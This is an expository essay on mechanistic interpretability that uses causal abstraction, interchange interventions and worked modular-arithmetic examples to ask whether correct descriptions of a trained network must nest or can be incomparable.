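# Whether a trained neural network implements one algorithm or several that do not nest

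## What it means to say that a network implements an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers usually state their results in the form "this network implements that algorithm". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, quotes a workshop definition that describes the work as reverse engineering "the algorithms implemented by neural networks". A network may have several correct descriptions that aren't coarser or finer versions of one another, though the definition's wording suggests that it has a single algorithm for researchers to find. Researchers have run into the possibility of several such descriptions on one of the smallest problems they study.

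The problem is addition modulo n, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by n and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so a meeting that starts at ten and lasts three hours ends at one.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. They concluded that one network adds angles (the "clock") while another averages points on a circle (the "pizza"), and called these qualitatively different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both kinds of network carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, and that clock and pizza are two ways of filling in its details. Seven months later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded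 Zhong and colleagues' two trained networks and found nearly identical geometry in their first layers. They concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm and that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

It isn't clear how far these papers disagree, partly because they define "algorithm" differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of networks that multiply, cites the clock and the pizza as proof that the task has multiple algorithmic solutions, then credits the later framework with unifying them, without reconciling the two statements. Zhong and colleagues tell algorithms apart by patterns in a network's outputs and gradients. McCracken and colleagues treat an abstract algorithm as a template, in the way that breadth-first search is the same search whether the program uses a linked list or a queue. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes that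 a network's internal states trace out. To tell whether two such claims conflict, we need a definition of "implements" that applies to both. The most developed candidate is a theory called causal abstraction.

### A network and an algorithm as the same kind of object

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of intermediate lists, its layers. Each number in a layer is a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, usually with a simple function applied on top. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come out right. (The transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained have a further kind of step, attention, but there too every number follows from earlier ones.)

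Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight and every intermediate number. In one sense, then, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. They still lack an account that a person can follow.

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. A high-level algorithm is a small causal model with named variables, which a researcher proposes as a description of what a network computes. The network is also a causal model, a very large one whose variables are its individual numbers. Because both are causal models, they can be compared. Work from 2026 still starts from this framework, including *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) and *Parasite Features* (2026), though the latter notes that several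 definitions of equivalence are called causal abstraction.

The usual small example is a same-or-different task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) writes this as (x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4). Psychologists have long used the task to test abstract thought, because solving it requires judging a relation between relations.

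Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the obvious solution as a circuit. Four inputs A1 to A4 each take the value 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they aren't, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2.

They also give a network, with weights set by hand, that solves the task. Its first hidden layer holds four numbers:

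$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

If the first two inputs are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1 and the other 0. The later layers use only the sums p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4, and they end in a single output number

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,p-0.99\,q\big).$$

This comes to 0 when the pairs are alike and to 0.01 when they aren't.

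### One intervention, worked through

To compare the two models, a researcher needs a mapping, a rule that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Here the inputs translate directly. B1 corresponds to the pair (h1, h2) and is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal; B2 corresponds to (h3, h4) in the same way; and C is 1 when y is 0. The mapping ignores the second hidden layer because it corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

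We can rule out some mappings immediately. For example, h1 alone cannot correspond to B1, because no rule could recover B1 from h1. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give h1 = 0, but B1 is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

Implementing an algorithm takes more than a mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's. Philosophers had earlier debated what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a program. An early answer, which Geiger, Harding and Icard trace to Hilary Putnam in 1967, required only that the system's states map onto the program's so that one sequence mirrors the other. Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle later argued that conditions this weak make implementation trivial. A common reply, which causal abstraction makes precise, is that the system must also behave as the program predicts when something interferes with it.

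An intervention is an interference that fixes a variable at a chosen value and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from another run. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input and, partway through, replaces some internal numbers with those the network produces on a "source" input. The table shows one case in the hand-built network, with (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base, (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and h1 and h2 replaced.

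| Run | h1, h2, h3, h4 | y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the base run, the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is no. In the source run, only the second pair is equal, so the answer is also no. After the swap, the network's state combines the source run's unequal first pair with the base run's unequal second pair. The algorithm predicts yes for this combination, and the network's output changes to 0, which means yes under the mapping. This agreement is informative because neither input produces a yes on its own.

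This network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source for a swap of B1 and another 256 for a swap of B2. The output matches the algorithm's prediction in every case, because the later layers depend only on p and q, and a swap replaces one of those sums with its value from the source.

The general condition, in Geiger, Harding and Icard's notation, is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

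for every intervention i that has a translation. L is the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level one (the algorithm); τ is the mapping on states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. There are two routes to an answer. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under that mapping, if both routes always lead to the same place.

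The phrase "that has a translation" excludes some states of the network. Suppose the researcher forces h1 and h2 to 5 and 5 while the second pair is equal. Taken literally, the mapping translates the two fives as "equal", so the algorithm predicts a yes. But p is now 10 and y is 0.1, so the network outputs a no. This doesn't refute the algorithm, because no input puts the network in that state, and Geiger, Harding and Icard allow the mapping to be undefined for such states. A claim of implementation therefore covers the states a network reaches on some set of inputs, not every state a researcher could force it into.

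### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Two models can agree on every input and still differ inside. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task. Its variable D1 records whether the first pair is equal, just as B1 does. Its variable D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. On all 16 inputs the two circuits give the same result. Now take the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) again and set the variable for the first pair to 0. In the original circuit the output changes from 0 to 1, while in the second nothing happens, because nothing downstream depends on D1. (A reversible recoding of the variables does turn the second circuit into the first, so the contrast holds only for someone who rules that recoding out.)

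Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers measure how closely they do with interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Any evidence IIA provides about the inner steps therefore comes from swaps between different inputs.

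In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task and used IIA to compare it with two algorithms. One was the two-equalities algorithm. The other has a single intermediate variable, which stores the identity of the first object, and does the rest of the computation in the last step. The network and both algorithms solve the task perfectly, so outputs alone can't show which algorithm the network implements. IIA for the two equalities reached 1.00 in the first layer in the best setting. For the other algorithm, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question.

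But the score of 1.00 depended on the mapping. When the researchers matched B1 and B2 with groups of individual neurons, the best IIA they found in that layer by exhaustive search was 0.60. They reached 1.00 by first rotating the layer, which means describing its state along new axes that each mix several neurons. An optimisation procedure chose the rotation. A poor score may therefore be due more to the mapping than to the network.

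A high score can also be misleading if the search has enough freedom. As a control, the same researchers ran their procedure on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. The procedure could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA climbed once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers treat this control as a check that the procedure can't build new behaviour out of random structure. That seems fair for networks of the size they had trained, but less so for very wide ones.

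Even a perfect score with a simple mapping may not show what a variable stands for. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, a language model further trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Its task was to tell whether the first sentence implies the second, as "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". An algorithm with a variable for the relation between the two words (does "taxi" entail "car"?) reached an IIA of 1.00. But the researchers could split the part of the layer matched with this variable almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into one piece for the identity of the first word and one for the identity of the second. The network was storing the two words, from which it could still work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. When they tried a similar split on the same-or-different network, looking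 for the identity of the first object inside the variable for the first equality, IIA stayed at about 0.5.

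## When two explanations are nested, equivalent or incomparable

In the BERT experiment, the identities of the two words determined the relation between them. The relation doesn't determine the words, because "cat" and "animal" are related in the same way as "taxi" and "car". The relation is therefore a coarser description of that part of the layer than the pair of words. People who speak of levels of explanation usually mean descriptions nested like this, but two correct descriptions of one system need not be nested.

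### Dropping distinctions

A description gives each state of a system a value. Description X lies above description Y if X follows from Y by dropping distinctions, which means that X never separates two states that Y treats alike. In that case there is a function q such that

$$X(s)=q(Y(s))\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

Given the two words, q looks up their relation, so q(taxi, car) is "entails". *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning* (2026) orders variables in the same way, but cautions that the links in such an order record abstraction, not causation. The two words determine the relation, but they don't cause it the way an earlier layer's output causes a later layer's.

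Two descriptions are nested if one lies above the other, and incomparable if neither does. They are equivalent if each lies above the other, which means they draw the same distinctions and differ only in the names of their values. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it can leave some pairs incomparable. A ladder is a set of descriptions with no incomparable pairs. A lattice may have incomparable pairs, but for any two of its descriptions it also contains a least detailed description from which both follow and a most detailed description that follows from each of them alone.

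Incomparable descriptions are easy to come by if anything counts as a description. A library can sort its books by height or by the author's birthday, and neither gives the other. An account of how a system works has to meet a further condition: its present value must determine its next one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states this as an equality between two procedures. Letting the system take a step and then coarsening must give the same result as coarsening first and then taking a step in the coarse description. If f is the system's step and g is the description's,

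$$X(f(s))=g(X(s))\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

A description that satisfies this condition is exact. Causal abstraction places the same condition on interventions, but here a time step replaces the intervention. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the general form of the condition the fundamental rule of abstraction and recover several published definitions of causal abstraction from it.

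### Counting to eight and counting to six

A counter modulo n shows a number from 0 to n − 1. At each tick the number goes up by 1, and after n − 1 it returns to 0.

When n = 6, the description "odd or even" is exact, because odd always follows even and even always follows odd. The description "below 3 or not" is not exact, because someone who knows only that the counter is below 3 can't tell whether it will still be below 3 after the next step. For example, 0 and 2 are both below 3, but 0 moves to 1 and 2 moves to 3.

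There are 203 ways to group the six states of a counter modulo 6, and only four are exact. If an exact description gives 0 and 4 the same value, it must also give 1 and 5 the same value, because 0 and 4 become 1 and 5 one tick later. The next ticks add the pairs 2 and 0, 3 and 1, 4 and 2, and 5 and 3. So 0, 2 and 4 all share a value, as do 1, 3 and 5, and the description can at most separate odd from even. For any n, an exact description that merges two states k apart also merges all states whose distance is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of k and n. The only exact descriptions of a counter modulo n are therefore the remainders modulo the divisors of n.

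*Prime Accessible Deterministic Automata* (Shen and Xu, 2026) proves the corresponding theorem for automata, which are machines with a set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. A cycle of length d is a coarser version of a cycle of length n exactly when d divides n.

The divisors of 8 are 8, 4, 2 and 1, which gives four exact descriptions:

| Description | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
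| Modulo 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Modulo 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modulo 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row follows from the one before it, so the descriptions are nested. For example, merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 turns remainders modulo 4 into remainders modulo 2. In binary, where 7 is 111 and 6 is 110, each step to the next row drops the leftmost digit.

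The digits have to go in that order. The middle digit runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, so a 0 is sometimes followed by another 0 and sometimes by a 1. Predicting the next middle digit therefore also requires the last digit. DeDeo (2011), in *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata*, builds a counter modulo 4 this way from two two-state counters. The top one alternates between even and odd without input from the lower one. The lower one receives the top one's state with each tick and tracks the second digit. Without the lower counter, the top one still works and gives a correct but less detailed account of the whole.

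For n = 6, the divisors are 6, 3, 2 and 1. There are again four exact descriptions, but they fit together differently:

| Description | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither the remainder modulo 2 nor the remainder modulo 3 determines the other. The numbers 0 and 3 agree modulo 3 but not modulo 2, and 0 and 2 agree modulo 2 but not modulo 3. The two descriptions are therefore incomparable, yet both are exactly right about the same machine, even under interventions. For example, if someone forces the counter from 1 to 4, the next state is 5. The same intervention sets the remainder modulo 2 to 0 and the remainder modulo 3 to 1. One step later they are 1 and 2, which are the remainders of 5.

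The two remainders together identify the state, since the six columns hold six different pairs, so their common refinement is the full counter. Their common coarsening is trivial: it treats all six states alike. Anything determined by the remainder modulo 2 alone must treat 0, 2 and 4 alike, and 1, 3 and 5 alike. If it is also determined by the remainder modulo 3 alone, it must treat 0 and 3 alike, which joins the two groups into one.

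Shen and Xu's second lemma, which covers the refinement, shows that two cycles running side by side amount to a single cycle whose length is the least common multiple of theirs. Lengths 2 and 3 give 6, while lengths 2 and 4 give only 4. They also show that a cycle can arise from two others that both lack it unless its length is a power of a prime. If two cycles together yield one of length 8, then 8 divides the length of one of them, because the power of 2 in a least common multiple is the larger of the powers of 2 in the two lengths. But a cycle of length 6 can arise from lengths 2 and 3, neither of which is a multiple of 6. By the same arithmetic, the exact descriptions of a counter form a ladder if n is a power of a prime, and otherwise some of them are incomparable.

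### Lattices, and orders that aren't lattices

On a clock that counts hours modulo 12, the remainders modulo 4 and modulo 6 are incomparable. Their common refinement is the remainder modulo 12, which is the clock's full state, because the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12. Their common coarsening is the remainder modulo 2, because their greatest common divisor is 2. This works for any two divisors of the modulus, so the exact descriptions of a counter form a lattice.

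Similar lattices exist for systems other than counters. Rodaro and Venturi (2025), in *The hereditariness problem for the Černý conjecture*, study the lattice of exact groupings of an automaton's states, which they call congruences. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, describe a lattice of self-contained levels of complex systems (Bernhard Geiger, not the Atticus Geiger of the papers on causal abstraction). Hartmanis and Stearns used the lattice of a machine's exact groupings as the basis for a theory of how to break the machine into smaller ones, as *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) recounts. The six-state counter shows why incomparable descriptions are useful for this, because one can build it from a two-state counter and a three-state counter that never need to communicate.

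However, a partial order need not be a lattice, and restricting which descriptions count can stop them from forming one. Suppose someone studying a counter modulo 36 accepts every exact description except the remainder modulo 6. The remainders modulo 12 and modulo 18 still have common coarsenings, including the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. But neither of those is a coarsening of the other, and the remainder modulo 6, which would have combined them, is excluded. So there is no most detailed common coarsening. Researchers who study networks often restrict which descriptions they accept, for instance by the number of variables or the kind of mapping, and they can't assume that the remaining descriptions form a lattice.

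If n is prime, its only divisors are n and 1, so a counter modulo n has no exact description between the full counter and the trivial one. For example, if an exact description of a counter modulo 7 merges 0 with 3, further ticks force it to merge 3 with 6, 6 with 2, 2 with 5, 5 with 1 and 1 with 4, which puts all seven states in one group. Rodaro and Venturi call a machine simple if its only exact groupings are these two extremes.

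This matters for the clock and the pizza because the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained add modulo 59. Any grouping of remainders that respects addition must respect adding 1, so it must be an exact grouping of the counter. Since 59 is prime, addition modulo 59 has no exact coarser version except the trivial one. If the clock and the pizza are both correct descriptions of one network, they must differ in the steps between input and output, rather than in the way that "modulo 2" and "modulo 3" do. Comparing those steps requires an order on algorithms with variables.

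### Grouping the variables of an algorithm

Because an algorithm has several variables, each with its own rule, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list three ways to drop distinctions: ignoring a variable, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They show that every grouping is a combination of these operations. The mapping for the hand-built same-or-different network used all three. It ignored the second hidden layer, merged h1 and h2 into a pair, and merged the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) of that pair into "unequal".

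Grouping an algorithm's values can fail in much the same way as "below 3" fails for the counter. In an example from the same paper, X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. Merging the two values of X leaves a model in which nothing determines whether Y is 2 or 3. But if one algorithm is an exact abstraction of a second, and the second is an exact abstraction of a network, then the first is also an exact abstraction of the network, as long as the mappings can be composed. This is why one algorithm can be said to "lie above" another.

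Groupings of variables can also form a lattice, though combining two groupings sometimes forces further merging. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) reports a theorem of this kind by Madaleno and colleagues for causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and a grouping is permitted only if the arrows between groups never form a loop. In a diagram with just two arrows, one from a to b and another from c to d, grouping a with d is permitted, and so is grouping b with c. Doing both creates a loop, because one arrow runs from the first group to the second and the other runs back. The most detailed permitted grouping that keeps a with d and b with c therefore puts all four variables in one group.

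### Two circuits that grouping can't connect

We call Geiger, Harding and Icard's two circuits for the same-or-different task M and M\*. M compares each pair (B1 and B2) and then compares the results. In the variant M\*, D1 replaces B1, D2 computes the final answer directly, and C copies D2.

Neither circuit can be obtained from the other by grouping. Each has seven variables with two values apiece, so ignoring or merging variables would leave too few, and merging a variable's two values would leave it with only one. Renaming can't turn one circuit into the other either, because it doesn't change how many variables each variable depends on. In M\*, D2 depends directly on four variables, while no variable in M depends directly on more than two.

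A recoding, by contrast, keeps every distinction and changes only the variables that express them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate it with a model that takes two input bits, stores them as two numbers rotated by 20 degrees, and outputs 1 if both bits are 1. The input (1, 0) is stored as about (0.94, −0.34) and (1, 1) as about (1.28, 0.60), so neither number is itself one of the bits. Rotating back recovers the bits and simplifies the output rule to "1 if the bits sum to 2". They regard the two models as equivalent descriptions of one causal set-up.

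Geiger, Harding and Icard turn M\* into M with a recoding that leaves every variable alone except D2. In its place they put a variable that is 1 if D1 equals D2:

| D1, D2 in M\* | B1, B2 in M |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the second line, for instance, the first pair is equal and the final answer is no, so the second pair must be unequal and B2 is 0. Each combination on the left matches exactly one on the right, so either can be recovered from the other.

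A traveller faces the same choice when recording a journey, either as departure time and duration or as departure time and arrival time. Each record can be worked out from the other, so neither is more detailed. But if the departure moves an hour later and the other recorded value stays fixed, the traveller arrives later under the first record and has a shorter journey under the second. In the same way, M and M\* contain the same information but differ in what it means to change one variable and leave the rest fixed.

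Circuits M and M\* need different interventions to produce the same effect. Setting B1 to 0 in M means fixing a single variable. In M\*, it means fixing D1 at 0 and also giving D2 a new rule, "1 if A3 and A4 differ", which no longer uses the first pair. (The paper prints the replacement for B1 = 1 here instead.) With the input (1, 1, 0, 1), M\* normally has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0 and answers no. After the double change, D1 is 0, D2 is 1 and the answer is yes, as it is in M when B1 is set to 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that such operations can look complex or unnatural, and ask whether anyone would want to say that M\* implements M.

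Their definition of implementation allows either answer because it doesn't fix which recodings are permitted. Under it, a network implements an algorithm if one can recode the network with a permitted recoding and then reach the algorithm by grouping. M\* implements M if every reversible recoding is permitted, but not if only rotations and other linear maps are. Linear maps preserve averages, so none can match the two columns of the table. In the left-hand column, the average of (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both (½, ½), but their partners on the right average to (½, 1) and (½, 0). A researcher can therefore accept the rotation of the trained same-or-different network and still consistently reject this recoding. Some recodings must be rejected, since without limits almost any network would implement almost any algorithm that solves its task.

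Both circuits can be correct about one network without any recoding. For example, a network could compute separately whether each of the two pairs is equal, compare the results in a further unit r, and output r, while also keeping a spare copy of the first comparison that nothing reads. Matching B1 and B2 with the two working comparisons makes M an exact grouping of the network. Matching D1 with the spare copy and D2 with r makes M\* an exact grouping too because, as in M\*, changing the spare copy doesn't affect the output and changing r does. The network therefore has two correct, incomparable algorithms if we permit only grouping, but one algorithm written in two ways if we permit any reversible recoding.

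The remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 are incomparable in a stronger sense. A recoded three-state counter is still a three-state counter, and 2 doesn't divide 3, so no reversible recoding makes either description a coarser version of the other.

### Four verdicts on two accounts of one network

When researchers offer two accounts of the same network, the comparison can come out in four ways.

| Verdict | What it takes to establish it | Example |
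|---|---|---|
| One account is false | No permitted mapping makes its predictions about interventions come true | The first-object algorithm for the trained same-or-different network |
| The accounts are nested | Both are correct, and grouping leads from one to the other but not back | Modulo 4 and modulo 2, for the counter modulo 8 |
| The accounts are the same under recoding | Both are correct, and a permitted reversible recoding turns one into the other | M and M\*, if every reversible recoding is permitted |
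| Both accounts are correct and incomparable | Both are correct, and no permitted grouping or recoding leads from either to the other | Modulo 2 and modulo 3, for the counter modulo 6 |

One suitable mapping is enough to show that two accounts are nested or that they are the same under recoding. It is harder to show that an account is false or that two accounts are incomparable, because that means showing that no suitable mapping exists. A low score under one mapping doesn't show that an account is false. In the same-or-different network, for example, the two-equalities algorithm scored well once the mapping included a rotation. Similarly, failing to find a mapping between two accounts doesn't show that they are incomparable. That takes an argument that rules out every permitted mapping, such as the one from divisors.

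Incomparable accounts don't have to contradict each other. A counter's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 never conflict, and the counter's full state determines both. Similarly, the complete list of any network's weights and internal values is a correct description that refines all of its exact groupings. But that list can't settle whether the network implements a single algorithm, because it is what needed explaining. The dispute is about whether the shorter descriptions, between the full list and the input-output behaviour, form a single nested sequence.

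For trained networks, the ordering of explanations may not be transitive. If an abstraction only has to be accurate to within some cutoff, X can be close enough to Y, and Y close enough to Z, while X is too far from Z.

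## The case for one algorithm described at successive levels

Someone who thinks a network has one algorithm can accept the first three verdicts but deny that the fourth ever applies. On this view, two correct accounts of a trained network are either nested or the same account written in different variables. The view owes much to the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that researchers should analyse any information-processing system, brain or computer, at three levels.

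### Marr's levels as a ladder

The top level, which Marr called the computational level, is the task, such as sorting a list of names. The middle level is the algorithm, such as bubble sort or merge sort. The bottom level is the physical realisation, which might be Python code running on a laptop or a person with a stack of index cards.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing whether AI systems could be conscious, read these levels as "successive coarse-grainings of the same system". One function, g, groups together all realisations that run the same algorithm. Another, h, groups together all algorithms that perform the same task:

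$$\text{realisations}\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\text{algorithms}\xrightarrow{\;h\;}\text{tasks}$$

The realisation therefore determines the algorithm, and the algorithm determines the task, but neither step runs backwards. This is a ladder with three rungs.

McCracken and colleagues use Marr's levels to explain why researchers disagreed about modular addition. Earlier work used "algorithm" for what one circuit does at one frequency, whereas they use it for the whole network's strategy. They think much of the confusion came from comparing descriptions at different levels. They place their own algorithm at Marr's computational level, which is odd, because that level is supposed to describe only the task. A strategy for the whole network presumably needs its own level, between the task and the circuits.

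Adding more levels of description would not threaten the one-algorithm view, but a second way of grouping the realisations might. The physical state determines the algorithm once g is chosen, but a different choice of g would make the same state determine a second algorithm just as firmly. Marr's scheme has one algorithm at its middle level because it assumes one from the start.

### How far researchers assume one true decomposition

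Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this assumption "the One True Decomposition" and argue that the field rarely examines it. Their evidence includes a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves that refers to "the true, disentangled features" and "ground truth network features". They concede in a footnote that some researchers seem more pluralist.

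The wording in other papers is mixed too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, asks how best to carve a network "at its joints", but adds "for the purposes of interpretability". It introduces the idea that networks implement neural algorithms as "one way of thinking". Yet after rejecting neurons, attention heads and layers as natural units, it asks what the natural units are, which assumes that some exist. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field believes in "a human-understandable, mechanistic description that can be uncovered". Read literally, this means the field believes that at least one such description exists.

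The assumption is most explicit in work on features, the properties of an input that a network's internal numbers encode. Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the hope of finding "a unique and complete list of atomic features" and give evidence against it. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones missed, and many of their entries were combinations of entries from a smaller dictionary.

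Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the most worked-out defence. They assume that a language model's state on input x is exactly

$$f(x)=z_1(x)\,a_1+\dots+z_M(x)\,a_M,$$

where each a is a fixed direction, each z measures how strongly a feature is present, and at most K of the M features are active at once. If the inputs vary richly enough over every combination of K features, this dictionary is the only efficient one. No other well-behaved dictionary that reproduces f exactly can describe every input with fewer than K features. Any dictionary with fewer entries must sometimes use at least 2K.

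They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which now takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree".

The theorem assumes that atomic features exist, so Peng and colleagues tested its consequences on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. The features were much more stable than the usual complaints about sparse autoencoders suggest, though about 30% lacked a match in at least one larger size.

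Even finding a unique set of atoms would not put all descriptions of the network in a single sequence, with each following from the one below. If "tree" and "sidewalk" are atoms, a description that covers only trees and another that covers only sidewalks both follow from the atoms, but neither follows from the other. Unique atoms would establish only that all descriptions in terms of features follow from the same lowest-level description.

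### Three arguments for a single algorithm

The most general argument is that a trained network is one causal system, so all true accounts of it must be compatible. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network's architecture and learned parameters jointly determine what it computes. Both stay fixed once training ends. Suppose two accounts are both causal abstractions of the network, and a researcher changes something inside it that both accounts cover. The network responds in only one way, and each account has to agree with that response under its own mapping, so the two can't contradict each other about it.

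Another argument is that algorithms that seem different often turn out to be versions of one template. McCracken and colleagues see the clock and pizza algorithms this way. They compare them to breadth-first search implemented with a queue or with a linked list, but that is an easy case, because programmers often build queues out of linked lists.

A template is a higher-level description of every program that follows it. But any two programs that solve the same task share a template, even if it only states the task, as "sort the list" does for bubble sort and merge sort. We learn something about a network's inner steps from a template if it rules out some other way of solving the task. Breadth-first search, for example, rules out depth-first search. On a map, breadth-first search visits every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on, whereas depth-first search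 follows each path to its end before trying another.

The choice of level also affects what counts as the same algorithm. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) describes an "abstraction scale" on which one must pick a point before comparing programs. For example, backtracking is a recognisable strategy in a programming language but has no clear definition in the elementary instructions of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At that level, even division and subtraction reduce to the same operations. Someone who thinks a network implements one algorithm, described at successive levels, can accept this and say that each level has one right answer.

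The remaining argument concerns accounts that conflict. If two accounts predict different outcomes for the same change to the same part of a network, at least one is false, and any test that both passed must have left that change out. For example, a test of outputs alone can't distinguish circuits M and M\*. By this argument, the many conflicting explanations that researchers have found in very small networks are evidence of weak tests. That seems right for false accounts that passed, but a stricter test can't rule out either of two true accounts. For example, a six-state counter can be described by its remainder modulo 2 or its remainder modulo 3, and both descriptions would pass any test.

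### Comparing algorithms by their implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also regard a fit between a network and a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. They call a high-level algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction an "interpretation", and suggest treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

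To make this precise, they fix an architecture and a class Π of permitted mappings. The set Π⁻¹(A) contains every way of filling in the architecture's rules (in effect, every setting of the weights) for which some permitted mapping makes A a causal abstraction with nearly the right outputs. The distance between two such implementations is the difference between their internal values over the task's inputs. The distance between two interpretations is then

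$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\,\Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big).$$

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. If the implementations of A₁ were at 0 and 1 on a line and those of A₂ at 0 and 4, the distance would be 3, because the point at 4 is 3 away from the nearest implementation of A₁, at 1.

The definition fits successive levels of description, since each more abstract level has a larger set of implementations. A complete description of the network, with a single permitted mapping, has one implementation, the network itself. If a description gives only inputs and outputs and every mapping is permitted, every network that solves the task implements it. Sun and Toneva also prove that if the level can be chosen freely, any two networks with the same outputs share an interpretation, because both reduce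 to the single step "input gives output". Saying that two networks run the same algorithm therefore adds nothing to saying that they give the same outputs, unless the level is specified.

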